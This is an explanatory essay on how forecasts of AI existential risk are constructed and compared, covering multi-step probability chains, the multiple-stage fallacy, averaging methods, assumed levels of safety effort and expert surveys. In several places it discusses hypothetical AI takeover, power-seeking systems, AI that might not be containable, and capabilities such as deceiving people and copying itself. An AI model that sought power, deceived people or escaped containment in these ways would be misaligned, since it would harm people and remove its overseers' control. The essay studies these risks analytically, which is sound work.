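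That 0.2% is well below the superforecasters' overall median of 1%. Part of the gap may come from multiplying medians. In separate questions, they gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it arrives by then, a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. The longer deadline explains some of the difference between 6% and 1%. The group also thought APS systems were 80% likely to be feasible by 2070, but AGI only 40% likely to arrive by then. The definitions differ, so the two answers are compatible, but Carlsmith wasn't sure the difference justified so large a gap.

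He didn't move far toward the superforecasters' estimates, because their written arguments hadn't persuaded him and he wasn't sure how much their record on short-term questions should count when forecasting events decades away. But he became somewhat more sceptical of his own view, partly because the superforecasters in the 2022 persuasion tournament had also given low estimates.

### Can multiplying make a risk look too small?

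In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage, which made his overall chance about 2%. By the following March, Trump had passed four of them. At 50% per stage, his chance of passing the last two was 25%, but prediction markets put it at 74%. Trump won the nomination.

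In a Facebook post about this forecast, Yudkowsky called the mistake the "multiple-stage fallacy" and described three ways people make it. They don't update their estimates for later stages enough when they imagine that the earlier ones have happened. They leave out other routes to the same result. And they avoid assigning very high probabilities, so they can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages.

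The first error is easy to make even for someone who knows about it. Suppose that a disaster requires three safeguards to fail, and that nobody knows whether the institutions running them are competent. If they are, each safeguard has a 10% chance of failing. If they aren't, each has a 90% chance. Both possibilities are equally likely, so the chance that any particular safeguard fails is 50%, and a careless forecaster multiplies three of these:

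0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%

The right answer is the average of the two cases:

0.5 × 0.1³ + 0.5 × 0.9³ = 36.5%

The careless forecaster is wrong by a factor of three because they ignore that the first failure is evidence that the institutions are incompetent, which makes the second failure much more likely. The correct conditional probabilities are 50%, 82% and 89%, which multiply to 36.5%. Multiplying the probabilities gives the right answer only if the forecaster takes the earlier failures into account at each step.

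Grossi (2025) raises a related concern in *What are the odds?* about "linear" models, in which a disaster happens only if a series of protective layers all fail. Grossi argues that someone with no idea how strong the layers are should think doom more likely than they might at first, because of how the layers are related.

Carlsmith did try to update on the earlier premises, and writes that the fourth became a lot more likely once he assumed the second and third. It is hard to check from outside whether he updated enough, but Kokotajlo's answers suggest that at least some people don't. Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. A reader who compared all the reviewers' answers found that, for 13 of the 15 pairs of premises, people who gave a high probability to one also tended to give a high probability to the other. This pattern would appear if general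 optimism or pessimism affected every answer. But with so few reviewers it is weak evidence, and it can't show whether each person properly conditioned each step on the earlier ones.

The second problem is that the estimate leaves out other routes to catastrophe, and Carlsmith agrees that this makes it too low. Someone might deploy an unsafe system by accident, or build one out of curiosity without any strong incentive, and a system that doesn't meet his definition might still seek power. He would add perhaps one or two percentage points for such cases. Soares's criticism seems larger. He thinks many things have to go right for humanity to survive, so people should divide survival into steps rather than catastrophe. Lifland also wanted more attention to what success would require.

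But dividing survival into steps can mislead people in the opposite direction. If survival requires three steps and a cautious person gives each an 80% chance, the estimated risk is 49%. With six steps, it is 74%. Reluctance to give a step a probability as high as 98% lowers the estimated chance of catastrophe in Carlsmith's format, and would lower the estimated chance of survival in this one.

### The case for writing out the steps

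Yudkowsky's harshest criticism was of Jeff Kaufman's list of everything that would have to go right for cryonics to work, meaning for future doctors to revive people frozen after death. Kaufman responded in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) and in a reply attached to Yudkowsky's post. He said that his estimates were already conditional, and that the alternative routes people had suggested were much less likely than the main one. He also wanted to see more examples of people using the method before anyone called it a fallacy. In the discussion of the post, someone who had made predictions for the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, recalled that its best forecasters used the method all the time.

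In the discussion under *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith says that people who don't divide a claim into parts may not notice how many things have to happen for it to be true. Suppose someone says without much thought that the risk by 2070 is 30%, but accepts Carlsmith's probabilities for feasibility and incentives. They must then give the other four premises a combined probability of 58%, or an average of about 87% each. They may well believe that, or they may realize they think a permanent loss of human power is quite unlikely even after a trillion-dollar disaster, and lower their estimate.

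Carlsmith tested his estimate by reducing the argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. He doesn't think this does much to rule out bias, because he had already worked with six premises for a long time and was deliberately keeping his answers consistent. A better test would ask one group for the overall probability and another for the probability of each step, without showing either group the other's format. A single forecaster can at least estimate both ways and, if the answers disagree as Kokotajlo's did, look for the step that explains the difference or a route to the outcome that the steps leave out.

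### "Dissolving" the risk

In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates used much the same chain to argue that the risk is far lower than most people worried about it think. Bates wrote the essay for a contest held by the Future Fund, a charitable fund that put the chance of catastrophe at about 15% if AGI is invented. Bates's headline estimate for out-of-control AGI is 1.6%.

The numbers came from a survey of 42 readers of Astral Codex Ten and two forums where people often discuss AI risk. Their answers for each step varied widely. For each step, Bates picked one person's answer at random, then multiplied the chosen answers together. After 5,000 repetitions, just over half of the products were below 3%, while around 5% of them were 50% or higher.

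Low results are common because one unlikely step can shrink the product sharply, and no other step can raise it, since no probability is above 100%. For example, five steps at 60% each multiply to 7.8%. Adding a sixth step at 10% lowers the product to 0.8%, while adding one that is certain leaves it at 7.8%.

To reduce the 5,000 products to one figure, Bates used the geometric mean of odds. This means converting each probability to odds, multiplying all *n* of them together, taking the *n*th root, and converting the result back to a probability. Other ways of summarizing the same survey give very different answers:

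| Summary | Result |
|---|---|
| Typical answer for each step, multiplied | 18.7% |
| Mean of the respondents' own products | 17.3% |
| Mean of the 5,000 mixed products | 9.65% |
| Geometric mean of odds, respondents' own products | 2.3% |
| Geometric mean of odds, mixed products | 1.6% |

Commenters on the essay objected that a probability of catastrophe should be an ordinary mean. Suppose that a fair coin has already settled how dangerous AI is. If it landed heads, the risk is 3%, and if it landed tails, the risk is 33%. Nobody has seen the coin. The chance of catastrophe is:

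0.5 × 3% + 0.5 × 33% = 18%

The geometric mean of odds for 3% and 33% is 11%, which is too low. If 200 planets each faced this situation, about 100 would have a 3% risk and the other 100 a 33% risk, so 3 planets would be lost from the first group and 33 from the second. That is 36 out of 200, or 18%. A government that planned for 11% would expect to lose only 22 and would spend too little on prevention.

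The essay's own results also show the problem. The risk was above 35% in 7.6% of the simulations. If we treat 7.6% as the chance that we live in a world that dangerous, such worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7%, to the probability of catastrophe, so the total can't be 1.6%.

Bates replied that there are good reasons to use the geometric mean of odds to combine different people's forecasts, and some commenters agreed. In tests on questions with known answers, the geometric mean has often done better than the ordinary mean. But the 5,000 products aren't anyone's forecasts. Bates interprets them as worlds people might be living in, and a person who doesn't know which world they are in should average the risk over all of them.

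Mixing different people's answers causes a further error because it ignores the correlation between each person's answers. If an optimist gives each of three steps 10% and a pessimist gives each 90%, their own products are 0.1% and 72.9%, with a mean of 36.5%. Mixing their answers at random lowers the mean to 12.5%, just as in the example of the three safeguards. In the real survey, mixing lowered the mean from 17.3% to 9.65%. Bates accepted that correlation between the steps was the essay's biggest limitation. The headline estimate also depends on a few very low answers. Leaving out the highest and lowest tenth of the answers for each step raises it from 1.6% to about 7%.

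A reader who thinks each of the 42 respondents is equally likely to be right should put the risk at about 17%, based on this survey. But the respondents came from communities that already took the risk seriously, so they may not deserve that trust.

Bates was still right that the average leaves something out, because in the coin example, an official who could find out how the coin had landed would do much less after heads than after tails. Bates therefore recommends spending more to find out whether the risk is high or low. The paper suggests starting with whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take over, which was one of the steps that best separated dangerous worlds from safe ones in the simulations. An official who has to act before finding out should use 18%.

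Interactive models let readers enter their own values for the steps. Bates published the spreadsheet behind the simulations, and Carlsmith experimented with Guesstimate, an online tool that accepts a range for each step instead of a single number. Replacing Carlsmith's value for the fifth premise with the superforecasters' 5% lowers the result from 5% to 0.6%. These tools do the multiplication, but a reader who changes an early step has to remember to reconsider all the later ones.

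### A chain with two steps

A chain can be as short as two steps. In 2026, a reader of the Effective Altruism Forum asked Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organization Redwood Research, for the probability of human extinction within ten years. Shlegeris put the chance of an AI takeover in that period at about 35%, and mostly agreed with a colleague, Ryan Greenblatt, about what would happen next. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt expects about half of the people alive to die if AI takes over, and gives a 25% chance that everyone does.

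0.35 × 0.25 = 8.75%

The takeover has to happen within ten years, but Greenblatt counts any extinction it causes in the following 300 years, so the 8.75% doesn't quite answer the reader's question. When the reader asked about timing, Greenblatt said that most of the deaths would probably come within a few years, but full extinction might take considerably longer. The chance of extinction within ten years by this route is therefore lower than 8.75%, though neither of them said by how much.

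The second step greatly affects how alarming the estimate looks. Shlegeris could give close to 35% in a survey about losing control and under 9% in one about extinction. A third figure, the average chance that someone alive today will die because of a takeover in the next ten years, is 17.5%.

Even with only two steps, a forecaster has to account for what the first implies about the second. Redwood Research's essay considers AI systems too impatient to accept even a short delay to spare people. Impatience makes extinction more likely after a takeover. But most kinds of impatience also make a takeover less likely, because an impatient AI has less to gain from a distant future and more reason to accept a deal with humans. If a takeover does happen, the AI behind it is therefore less likely to be impatient than AI systems in general, and a forecaster who forgets this will overestimate the risk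 of extinction.

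## How much safety effort does an estimate take for granted?

The chance of an AI catastrophe depends partly on how hard people work to prevent one, so every forecaster assumes some level of effort, whether or not they mention it. In August 2019, Adam Gleave, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, gave estimates for three levels of effort in an interview published by AI Impacts as *Conversation with Adam Gleave*. The interviewers first asked him to imagine that effective altruists weren't pushing for AI safety and that no safety movement existed outside ordinary AI research. Assuming that someone built advanced AI, he gave a 60–70% chance that it would pose "a significant risk of harm". He thought the chance might fall to 30–40% if the safety community kept growing at its 2019 pace, and to 10–20% in the best case.

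So someone could accurately quote Gleave as saying either 70% or 10%. Neither figure is a P(doom), because AI can pose a significant risk without causing a catastrophe, and Gleave was reasonably optimistic that things would work out even without a safety community.

His other answers help explain the two ends of this range. He thought there was about a 10% chance that the problem is so hard that safety researchers can probably do nothing about it, which would leave a risk of about 10% even with a very large effort. He also thought there was a 20–30% chance that ordinary AI researchers would solve the problem anyway unless they were completely careless, so the risk without a safety movement would be at most 70–80%.

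Estimates of AI risk can use four baselines for effort:

- No safety work: nobody works on making AI safe, or nobody from a particular group does.
- Today's level: money, people and rules stay as they are.
- Expected effort: people do whatever the estimator thinks they will really do.
- A named higher level: people make some larger effort that the question describes.

Only an estimate based on the expected amount of safety effort is a forecast of what will happen. Estimates based on any other amount are conditional on that amount.

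### What "no extra effort" leaves in place

The same month, AI Impacts interviewed another Berkeley doctoral student, Rohin Shah. In *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, the interviewer asked how likely things are to go well by default, "without additional intervention by us doing safety research". Shah said 80 to 90%, then leaned towards 90%.

The "us" in Shah's estimate meant longtermists, people who consider protecting the long-run future a moral priority, so the 10% risk still assumes safety work by other people. He expected AI to improve gradually, so that systems would fail in small ways before they could fail in large ones, and he expected ordinary AI researchers to fix the underlying problem each time. He also thought the organizations building AI would be careful, since extinction would be as bad for them as for anyone else. If AI instead went from below human level to far above it within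 a week, leaving no time for any of this, he put the chance of doom at roughly 70%, though he trusted that number even less than his others.

Shah's estimate also covered a narrower outcome than it first appeared to. Bergal reported it in *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism* as a 90% chance that AI systems "will be safe without additional intervention". A reader pointed out that the interview's summary covered only human extinction caused by AI systems working against people, and Shah replied that this narrower version was right. He also warned against taking the number too seriously, because on another day he might have said 80% or 95%, though probably not 70% or 99%.

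The August 2020 poll of AI safety and governance researchers reported in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) used a similar baseline. Respondents judged which scenario would be to blame for a catastrophe, and also estimated how likely a catastrophe was if people aligned with longtermism, effective altruism or rationalism put no further money or work into AI safety and governance. The question ruled out further effort only from these three overlapping movements, so companies, governments and most AI researchers could still work on safety. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, gives the median as about 25%, compared with about 10% when the question made no assumption about effort. But the post describes the 25% as the risk if "we" make no directed effort to prevent a catastrophe, which sounds as though nobody tries.

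Removing only one group has become harder to imagine since then. Shah now leads Google DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team. In a December 2025 podcast interview with Rob Wiblin, he called company safety teams "probably the biggest force" in making AI systems technically safe. Removing people like Shah from the scenario would also remove some of the company work that the question was meant to leave in place.

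In that interview, Shah still didn't expect catastrophic misalignment by default, but he found it plausible enough to justify a lot of work. He gave no percentage. He may have meant something different by "default" in 2019, so we can't tell from the two interviews whether he has become more or less worried about the technology.

The economist Robin Hanson, whom AI Impacts also interviewed in 2019, thought the timing of the work mattered more than the amount. According to Shah's *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists*, Hanson wanted perhaps a hundred people to watch the problem and most of the effort to wait until there were concrete designs. On that view, removing the safety research of 2019 would barely change the risk, but removing the research done just before advanced AI arrives might change it a lot. A question worded only as "no extra effort"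 doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

### Keeping effort as it is

"Business as usual" can describe very different amounts of safety effort. Suppose that 500 people work on AI safety and that their number has been growing by 15% a year. In 20 years, there would still be 500 if the number stayed constant, about 8,000 if it kept growing at the same rate, and 50,000 if safety kept its share of an AI industry that grew a hundredfold. Gleave assumed steady growth for the middle estimate, while Beard and colleagues' definition, under which people keep working about as hard as they do now, is closer to a constant number.

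A question can also specify one kind of safety effort and leave the rest open, as the 2026 survey at Harvard did. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, and Nate Soares asked the audience at a public event the extinction-or-disempowerment question from Grace and colleagues' survey. They then told people to assume that companies developing AI "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". This assumption may even imply less regulation than existed in 2026, but it doesn't specify what the companies do themselves. One respondent might picture them racing ahead with no safety work, while another might picture them voluntarily hiring large safety teams.

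The event was about Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then Kestin asked him questions and raised counterarguments for another 35, and then the audience asked questions. Of about 180 attendees, 89 completed the survey both before and after the event. Respondents chose from seven ranges, and the means use the midpoint of each range.

| | Median | Mean |
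|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Harvard audience, before the event | 40–60% | 50.5% |
| Harvard audience, after the event | 60–80% | 56.9% |

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* warns that the word "unimpeded" may have raised the audience's answers relative to the researchers'. It also notes that the audience had chosen to attend an event with a provocative title, and that AI had advanced considerably since 2023.

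The word alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large. For it to do so, a researcher who answered 5% to the original question would have to answer 50% to the new one. That would make sense only if the researcher had already assumed, when answering 5%, that governments and other outsiders would prevent nine-tenths of the risk. A few researchers may expect regulation to be that effective, but the difference between the two groups of respondents probably matters more.

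### Counting on a response

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance that unaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at 1 in 10. He deliberately allowed for the possibility that people will make substantial efforts to reduce the risks. If he had assumed that concern and resources would stay where they were, his estimates would have been "substantially higher". He thought such numbers would be misleading, because people will probably respond as the dangers grow.

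Ord uses Russian roulette to suggest how large this allowance is. He writes that humanity was heading for a game with two bullets in the gun, but he expects people to remove one before pulling the trigger. With six chambers, that lowers the risk from 1 in 3 to 1 in 6. These figures cover all existential risks and don't show how much of the reduction comes from lower AI risk. If AI risk also halved, Ord's 10% estimate for AI would correspond to 20% under business as usual.

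A different calculation from Ord's estimate also gives 20%. *Why is Toby Ord's likelihood of human extinction due to AI so low?* quotes him starting from what he took to be the expert community's view, a roughly one in two chance that AI able to outperform people at almost every task will arrive this century. Dividing his 10% by that 50% gives a 20% risk if such AI is built, assuming all of the danger comes from it. This 20% still allows for the response Ord expects, while the first 20% still allows for the chance that nobody builds the AI. Removing both allowances would give 40%. The same beliefs can therefore give 10%, 20% or 40%, depending on what the question assumes.

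Shah's and Ord's best-known estimates both put the risk at 10%, but Shah assumed no action from longtermists, while Ord assumed that people would respond and also allowed for the AI not being built. In the comments on Bergal's post, Shah tried to make the two estimates comparable by supposing that longtermists would halve the risk, which gave him an estimate of 5% with the effort he expected.

| Assumption | Shah | Ord |
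|---|---|---|
| No action from longtermists | 10% | Not given |
| Expected effort | 5% | 10% |
| Expected effort, and AGI arrives this century | Slightly over 5% | 20% |

In the last row, Ord's estimate is about four times Shah's. Shah didn't think this was much of a disagreement, given how uncertain both numbers are. The two estimates also don't cover exactly the same outcomes, because Shah considered only AI systems that work against people.

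Shah also guessed that if longtermists made a surprisingly large effort, the risk might fall only to 1 in 25 or 1 in 30 (about 3–4%), because extra work would bring diminishing returns. If their work was very *successful*, he could imagine a risk of 1 in 1,000. Asking forecasters to assume successful safety work gives them much of the answer. It also assumes an outcome that a government can't guarantee by deciding to make a large effort.

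Later in the discussion, Shah realized that he hadn't given enough weight to the possibility of a sudden jump in AI ability. He added about five percentage points to his estimate of the risk without longtermists and four to his estimate with them, raising the two to roughly 15% and 9%. This change in his view of the technology also lowered his estimate of the share of the risk that longtermists remove, from half to 40%.

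Estimates that include an expected response are the right ones for someone who only wants to know what will happen, but changes in them are harder to interpret. Three people in the adversarial collaboration lowered their estimates after the reaction to GPT-4, and without an explanation, a reader might have thought they had come to trust the technology. Shah reports that Ord still prefers to state no conditions, because it is usually unclear what a condition includes, although Ord liked the phrase "without action from longtermists" when they talked.

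### Imagining a much larger effort

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano, an AI safety researcher, guessed that failing to align AI makes the future 10% worse than it would otherwise be, though he said he had made up the number. The 10% is a loss of expected value, so it could mean a 10% chance of losing everything or a larger chance of losing less. Christiano thought a really good understanding of the problem might reduce the loss to 5%, and later suggested that a thousand people working full time for 20 years could halve the risk.

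In several of these estimates, safety effort cuts the risk by about half. Shah supposed that longtermists would halve it, and Gleave's first two answers roughly imply the same. The agreement may not mean much, since a half is an easy guess when someone asks how much an effort might help.

*"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) has the most detailed description of a higher level of effort. Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sent two questions to about 117 people at organizations that worked on long-term AI risk, including OpenAI, DeepMind and Open Philanthropy, and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Both questions asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been". In the first question, the cause was humanity doing too little technical AI safety research, and in the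 second, it was AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended.

Bensinger defined "too little" by asking respondents to compare the real future with that of a world as similar as possible, except that it had made a huge effort on technical safety. One example was a world where scientists learn to run copies of human brains on computers, which lets ten thousand well-coordinated top researchers study the problem for 200 years of their own experience, well before anyone builds AGI. The example assumes that the technology changes nothing else. The researchers would do two million years of work, a hundred times as much as Christiano's thousand people would do in 20 years.

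Forty-four people replied. On average, they put the risk from too little research at about 30% (median 20%) and the risk from AI not doing what its deployers intended at about 40% (median 30%).

The two averages suggest how much of the risk the imagined programme would remove. If research helps only by preventing AI from going against its deployers' intentions, then respondents thought, on average, that the programme would remove 30 of the 40 percentage points of risk and leave 10. But one respondent gave a higher probability for the first question (10%) than for the second (5%), because such a large programme might also find ways to prevent nuclear war and other failures of coordination. For anyone who reasoned like this, subtracting the first answer from the second doesn't show how much risk would remain.

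Others expected research to leave much of the danger in place. One person, who gave 20% and 90%, said that technical research was necessary but humanity also needed a major effort on a much wider range of things. Another, who gave 26% and 66%, listed three reasons for the gap: whoever builds the AI might apply the solution badly or not at all, safe AI might always be less capable and lose out to competitors, or the problem might have no solution. A third gave 15% and 30%, assuming that the ten thousand researchers would hand a blueprint to someone else, who might ignore it. If the assumption had been that the researchers would build the AGI themselves, this person would have raised the first answer to about 30%, which means that the researchers' work would prevent nearly all of the risk.

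Shah's experience at Google DeepMind supports the people who separated research from its use. He told Wiblin that his team mostly knows what to do and has more trouble getting it done. Gemini, the company's main AI model, has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements, and a change that makes it safer can unexpectedly make it worse at something else. In those conditions, doubling the amount of research might improve safety by much less than a factor of two.

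Bensinger's description was careful, but respondents didn't all imagine the same thing. One, who gave 50% and 70%, pictured alignment research going "much better" rather than an ideal effort by a whole civilization. Bensinger also advises caution because people's views may have affected whether they replied, and some may have known that Bensinger thought the risk was high. At least five respondents worked at Bensinger's institute.

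### Seeing an effort and causing one

One of Bensinger's respondents reasoned that a civilization willing to carry out the imagined programme must also be willing to pause everything else and accept less competitive AI systems, and that this willingness would remove most of the risk. This answer credited the programme with the benefits of the kind of society that would run it, although Bensinger had asked people to imagine that nothing else was different. Another respondent called this problem a "confounder", meaning something that affects both the amount of effort and the risk. A world that worked so hard on technical safety would probably also work harder on governance and ethics.

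A confounder can also make useful effort look harmful. Suppose AI is either hard or easy to make safe, and nobody knows which. In either case, high effort halves the risk. People can see some warning signs, so they are more likely to make a high effort if the problem is hard.

| | Hard world | Easy world |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that this is the real world | 50% | 50% |
| Risk without high effort | 40% | 4% |
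| Risk with high effort | 20% | 2% |
| Chance that people make a high effort | 80% | 20% |

If someone learns only that people are making a high effort, they should conclude that there is an 80% chance that the world is hard. If they learn that people aren't, there is only a 20% chance. The risks are then:

With high effort: 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 2% = 16.4%

Without high effort: 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 4% = 11.2%

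The risk is higher when people make a safety effort, even though that effort halves the risk in both scenarios. Similarly, patients in intensive care die more often than patients on other wards because they were sicker to begin with.

Now suppose that a government can impose a high effort whichever world this is. Its decision provides no evidence about whether the problem is hard, so each world keeps its 50% chance:

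Nobody makes a high effort: 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 4% = 22%

The government imposes a high effort: 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 2% = 11%

An official who relied on the first pair of numbers would think that safety work increases the risk by about half, when the second pair shows that it halves the risk. A forecaster who expected people to behave as in the table would put the overall risk at 13.8%, but that number doesn't measure the effect of safety work.

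The bias can just as easily make safety work look more effective than it is. Suppose AI is dangerous mainly where companies are reckless, and reckless companies also do little safety work. If high effort occurs in 20% of the dangerous worlds and 80% of the safer ones, the risk is 5.6% in worlds with high effort and 32.8% in worlds without it. Safety work then seems to reduce the risk almost sixfold, even though it still only halves it. Bensinger's first respondent was thinking of a case like this.

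So a survey question about effort should include the reason the effort changes. Bensinger's did, by asking respondents to consider worlds that were otherwise as similar as possible. Clarke and colleagues also told respondents to assume no other important changes, including in what people believed about the importance of AI risk. The Harvard question gives no reason for companies being unimpeded. Respondents might lower their estimates if they suppose that governments left the companies alone because AI looked safe, or raise them if they suppose that the companies had become too powerful to regulate.

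One way to avoid this is to give the change a cause unrelated to how dangerous AI is. For example, respondents could be asked to suppose that a billionaire who knew nothing about AI had left $10 billion to safety research. They would then have no reason to infer that the problem was harder, or society wiser, than they had thought.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Rowe and Beard noted that a forecast can change how much safety effort people make. In the example above, a forecaster might announce that the risk is 22% if nobody makes a high effort. If the announcement frightens governments into making one, the risk falls to 11%. The forecast is still correct, because it gave the risk without a high effort. Some people will call it a false alarm if no catastrophe follows, but even without a high effort there was a 78% chance of avoiding one.

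A forecaster who gives one number without conditions has to allow for how people will react to it. Suppose that the chance of a high effort is always twice the published estimate. Publishing 22% would give a 44% chance of a high effort and lower the risk to about 17%, so the estimate would be too high. Publishing 18% would give a 36% chance of a high effort:

0.36 × 11% + 0.64 × 22% ≈ 18%

This estimate stays accurate after people read it. But to make it, the forecaster had to predict how strongly those people would react, which may be harder than predicting anything about AI.

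Christiano disagrees with researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about how people will respond to evidence of danger. He told AI Impacts that hardly anyone wants to build AI that works against them, so people can do more about the danger as the case for it becomes clearer and stronger. He didn't find the case conclusive in 2019, so he wasn't surprised that it had failed to persuade most people, and he expected better evidence to appear if the problem was very hard. As he understood them, the institute's researchers thought the evidence was already strong. If strong evidence hasn't persuaded people, there is less reason to expect warnings to make them act in time. Two people who agree about the technology could therefore give different risk estimates because they expect different responses to the evidence.

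The Harvard event offers a little evidence that warnings can win support. The share of respondents who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 73% before the event to 85% afterwards. Estimates of the risk rose most among newcomers. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine moved to a higher range and none to a lower one, while two of the ten self-described experts moved down and none moved up. But agreeing with a statement is much easier than paying for safety research or obeying a new law, and most of this audience was already worried. The higher estimates are consistent with warnings reducing risk, because respondents were asked to assume that outsiders would mostly leave the companies alone.

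Shah's optimism depended on AI researchers noticing problems and fixing them properly. If enough of those researchers read that things will probably be fine and relax, his estimate of the risk could become too low, just as a warning can become too high when people act on it. One reader of Shah's interview ended a comment on Bergal's post less worried about AI than before.

In Shah's summary, Hanson says that AI safety has thousands of "fans" who turn researchers' careful views into confident predictions of doom, and that people learn to ignore arguments about AI risk when doom doesn't arrive. A warning that leads people to prevent a catastrophe may have the same effect, because the public sees no catastrophe either way.

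Sometimes no single estimate can be right, because publishing it changes how much safety effort is made. Suppose that the risk is 22% if governments do nothing and 11% if they impose a high effort, which they will do only if the published estimate is at least 15%. Any estimate of 15% or more then leads to a risk of 11%, and any lower estimate leads to a risk of 22%, so no estimate can match the risk that results. The forecaster can avoid this problem by publishing both the estimate for high effort and the estimate for no action, since both stay true whatever governments decide.

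## How far do estimates fall when experts assume safeguards?

When an expert estimates a risk with and without a safety measure, the difference is the reduction they expect from that measure. An early survey instead varied who builds the AI. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports the answers of 21 people at a 2009 conference on AGI. They gave separate estimates of the chance of a bad outcome for humanity if the first AI able to pass for a human in conversation came from an open-source project, the US military, or a private company seeking profit.

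Answers varied enormously in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010). Four respondents put the risk above 60% whoever built the AI. Only four gave the same figure for all three builders, and the others disagreed about which builder was the most dangerous. Some worried mainly about the AI itself and others about the people controlling it. This may explain part of the disagreement, since someone who thinks nobody could control such an AI has little reason to care who owns it.

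Respondents also estimated how much sooner the AI would arrive if research got an extra $100 billion a year, and most moved their dates by only a few years. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* mentions that, because of a typo, some of them read "$1 billion" instead. An average of all the answers would therefore combine estimates for two different amounts without showing it.

### 24 risks, two scenarios

In their 2025 Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues asked experts to rate AI risks under different assumed levels of safety effort. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds. To qualify, a person needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions. Almost half worked at universities, and nine worked at leading AI companies. Participants rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for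 environmental harm to 163 for AI systems whose decisions nobody can explain.

In the business-as-usual scenario, organizations and governments keep up their existing practices but add no measures aimed at AI risks. In the other scenario, they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI". For each scenario, the experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm in the next five years. One expert on discrimination by AI systems, for example, put 70 points on "substantial" harm and 30 on "severe" under business as usual. With mitigations, this expert put 60 on substantial, 20 on severe and 20 on milder outcomes.

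This expert put nothing on the top level, "catastrophic", but many others did. The table shows the average number of points experts put on that level for five of the risks. "Dangerous capabilities" means an AI's abilities to do things such as deceive people, design weapons or spread copies of itself, whether the harm comes from a criminal, an accident or the AI's own goals. "Competitive dynamics" means companies or countries racing one another and releasing unsafe systems as a result.

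| Chance of catastrophic harm, late 2025 to late 2030 | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralization | 18% | 11% | 39% |
| AI misalignment | About 17% | 9% | 47% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

The relative falls are approximate, because Saeri and colleagues rounded the mitigation figures to whole numbers.

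The order of the first column isn't reliable. The 95% confidence intervals for dangerous capabilities (16.9% to 26.4%) and competitive dynamics (12% to 21.6%) overlap, so a different sample of similar experts might well have reversed them. The intervals also cover only the variation in which experts took part, and don't account for the possibility that the whole field is too pessimistic or too optimistic.

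In most rows, experts' risk estimates fall by a little under half when they assume mitigations, similar to the reductions Gleave, Shah and Christiano suggested for other kinds of effort. If some experts chose a half because it was an easy guess, the Delphi format may have spread that guess, since participants saw one another's answers before revising their own.

The larger fall for competitive dynamics may come partly from the wording. A race is dangerous because the people in it neglect safety, and the mitigation scenario assumes that organizations and governments make an effort on safety, so it removes some of this risk by definition. The same is true of "governance failure", another of the 24 risks, which is largely the failure of governments to do what the scenario assumes they do.

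### Why every risk stayed above 5%

Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm under business as usual. With mitigations, none of the 24 fell below 5%, but only five remained above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralization.

The experts gave some reasons for this in their comments. One wrote that dangerous abilities are hard to predict, even with safety measures in place, because they emerge as developers make AI systems larger. Another called power centralization the hardest risk to reduce, because the companies that develop AI are also best placed to profit from it, which technical fixes won't change. Others thought that cyberattacks by governments and criminals will never stop, that large models will keep using a lot of energy, and that inequality has causes much older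 than AI. If these experts are right, five years of cost-effective measures can reduce such risks but can't come close to removing them.

It is surprising that all 24 risks stayed above 5%, because they include exposure to toxic content and AI systems that work less well for some groups of people. The scale partly explains this, because a harm counts as catastrophic if it reaches the top level in any of ten areas. The financial threshold is $100 billion, which the world economy could lose over five years without most people noticing a catastrophe.

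Averaging also keeps the figures up. If four-fifths of the experts see no chance of catastrophe and the rest see a 25% chance, the mean is still 5%. Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed most about this end of the scale.

The answer format may also have raised the estimates by a few points, because people who have to divide 100 points among five boxes may not like to leave one empty. An expert on toxic content wrote that a catastrophe from this cause alone was unlikely within five years, but still gave it a small probability. The rating for harm to AI systems themselves is the clearest sign of a problem. None of the ten areas of harm covered AI systems, and several experts said their answers reflected confusion about the question. The estimate for this risk was still 5% or more, so a few per cent on this scale may mean very little.

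The Delphi figures also seem high compared with those from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey. Experts in that survey considered any AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. Assuming such an event eventually happens, they gave only a one-in-four chance that it happens by 2031. The Delphi experts gave a 21.5% chance that dangerous capabilities alone would cause a catastrophe by late 2030, even though their threshold for loss of life was more than a million deaths. The Delphi scale also counted damage to things like democracy and privacy, which accounts for some of the difference. The rest may come from who took part, since Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts.

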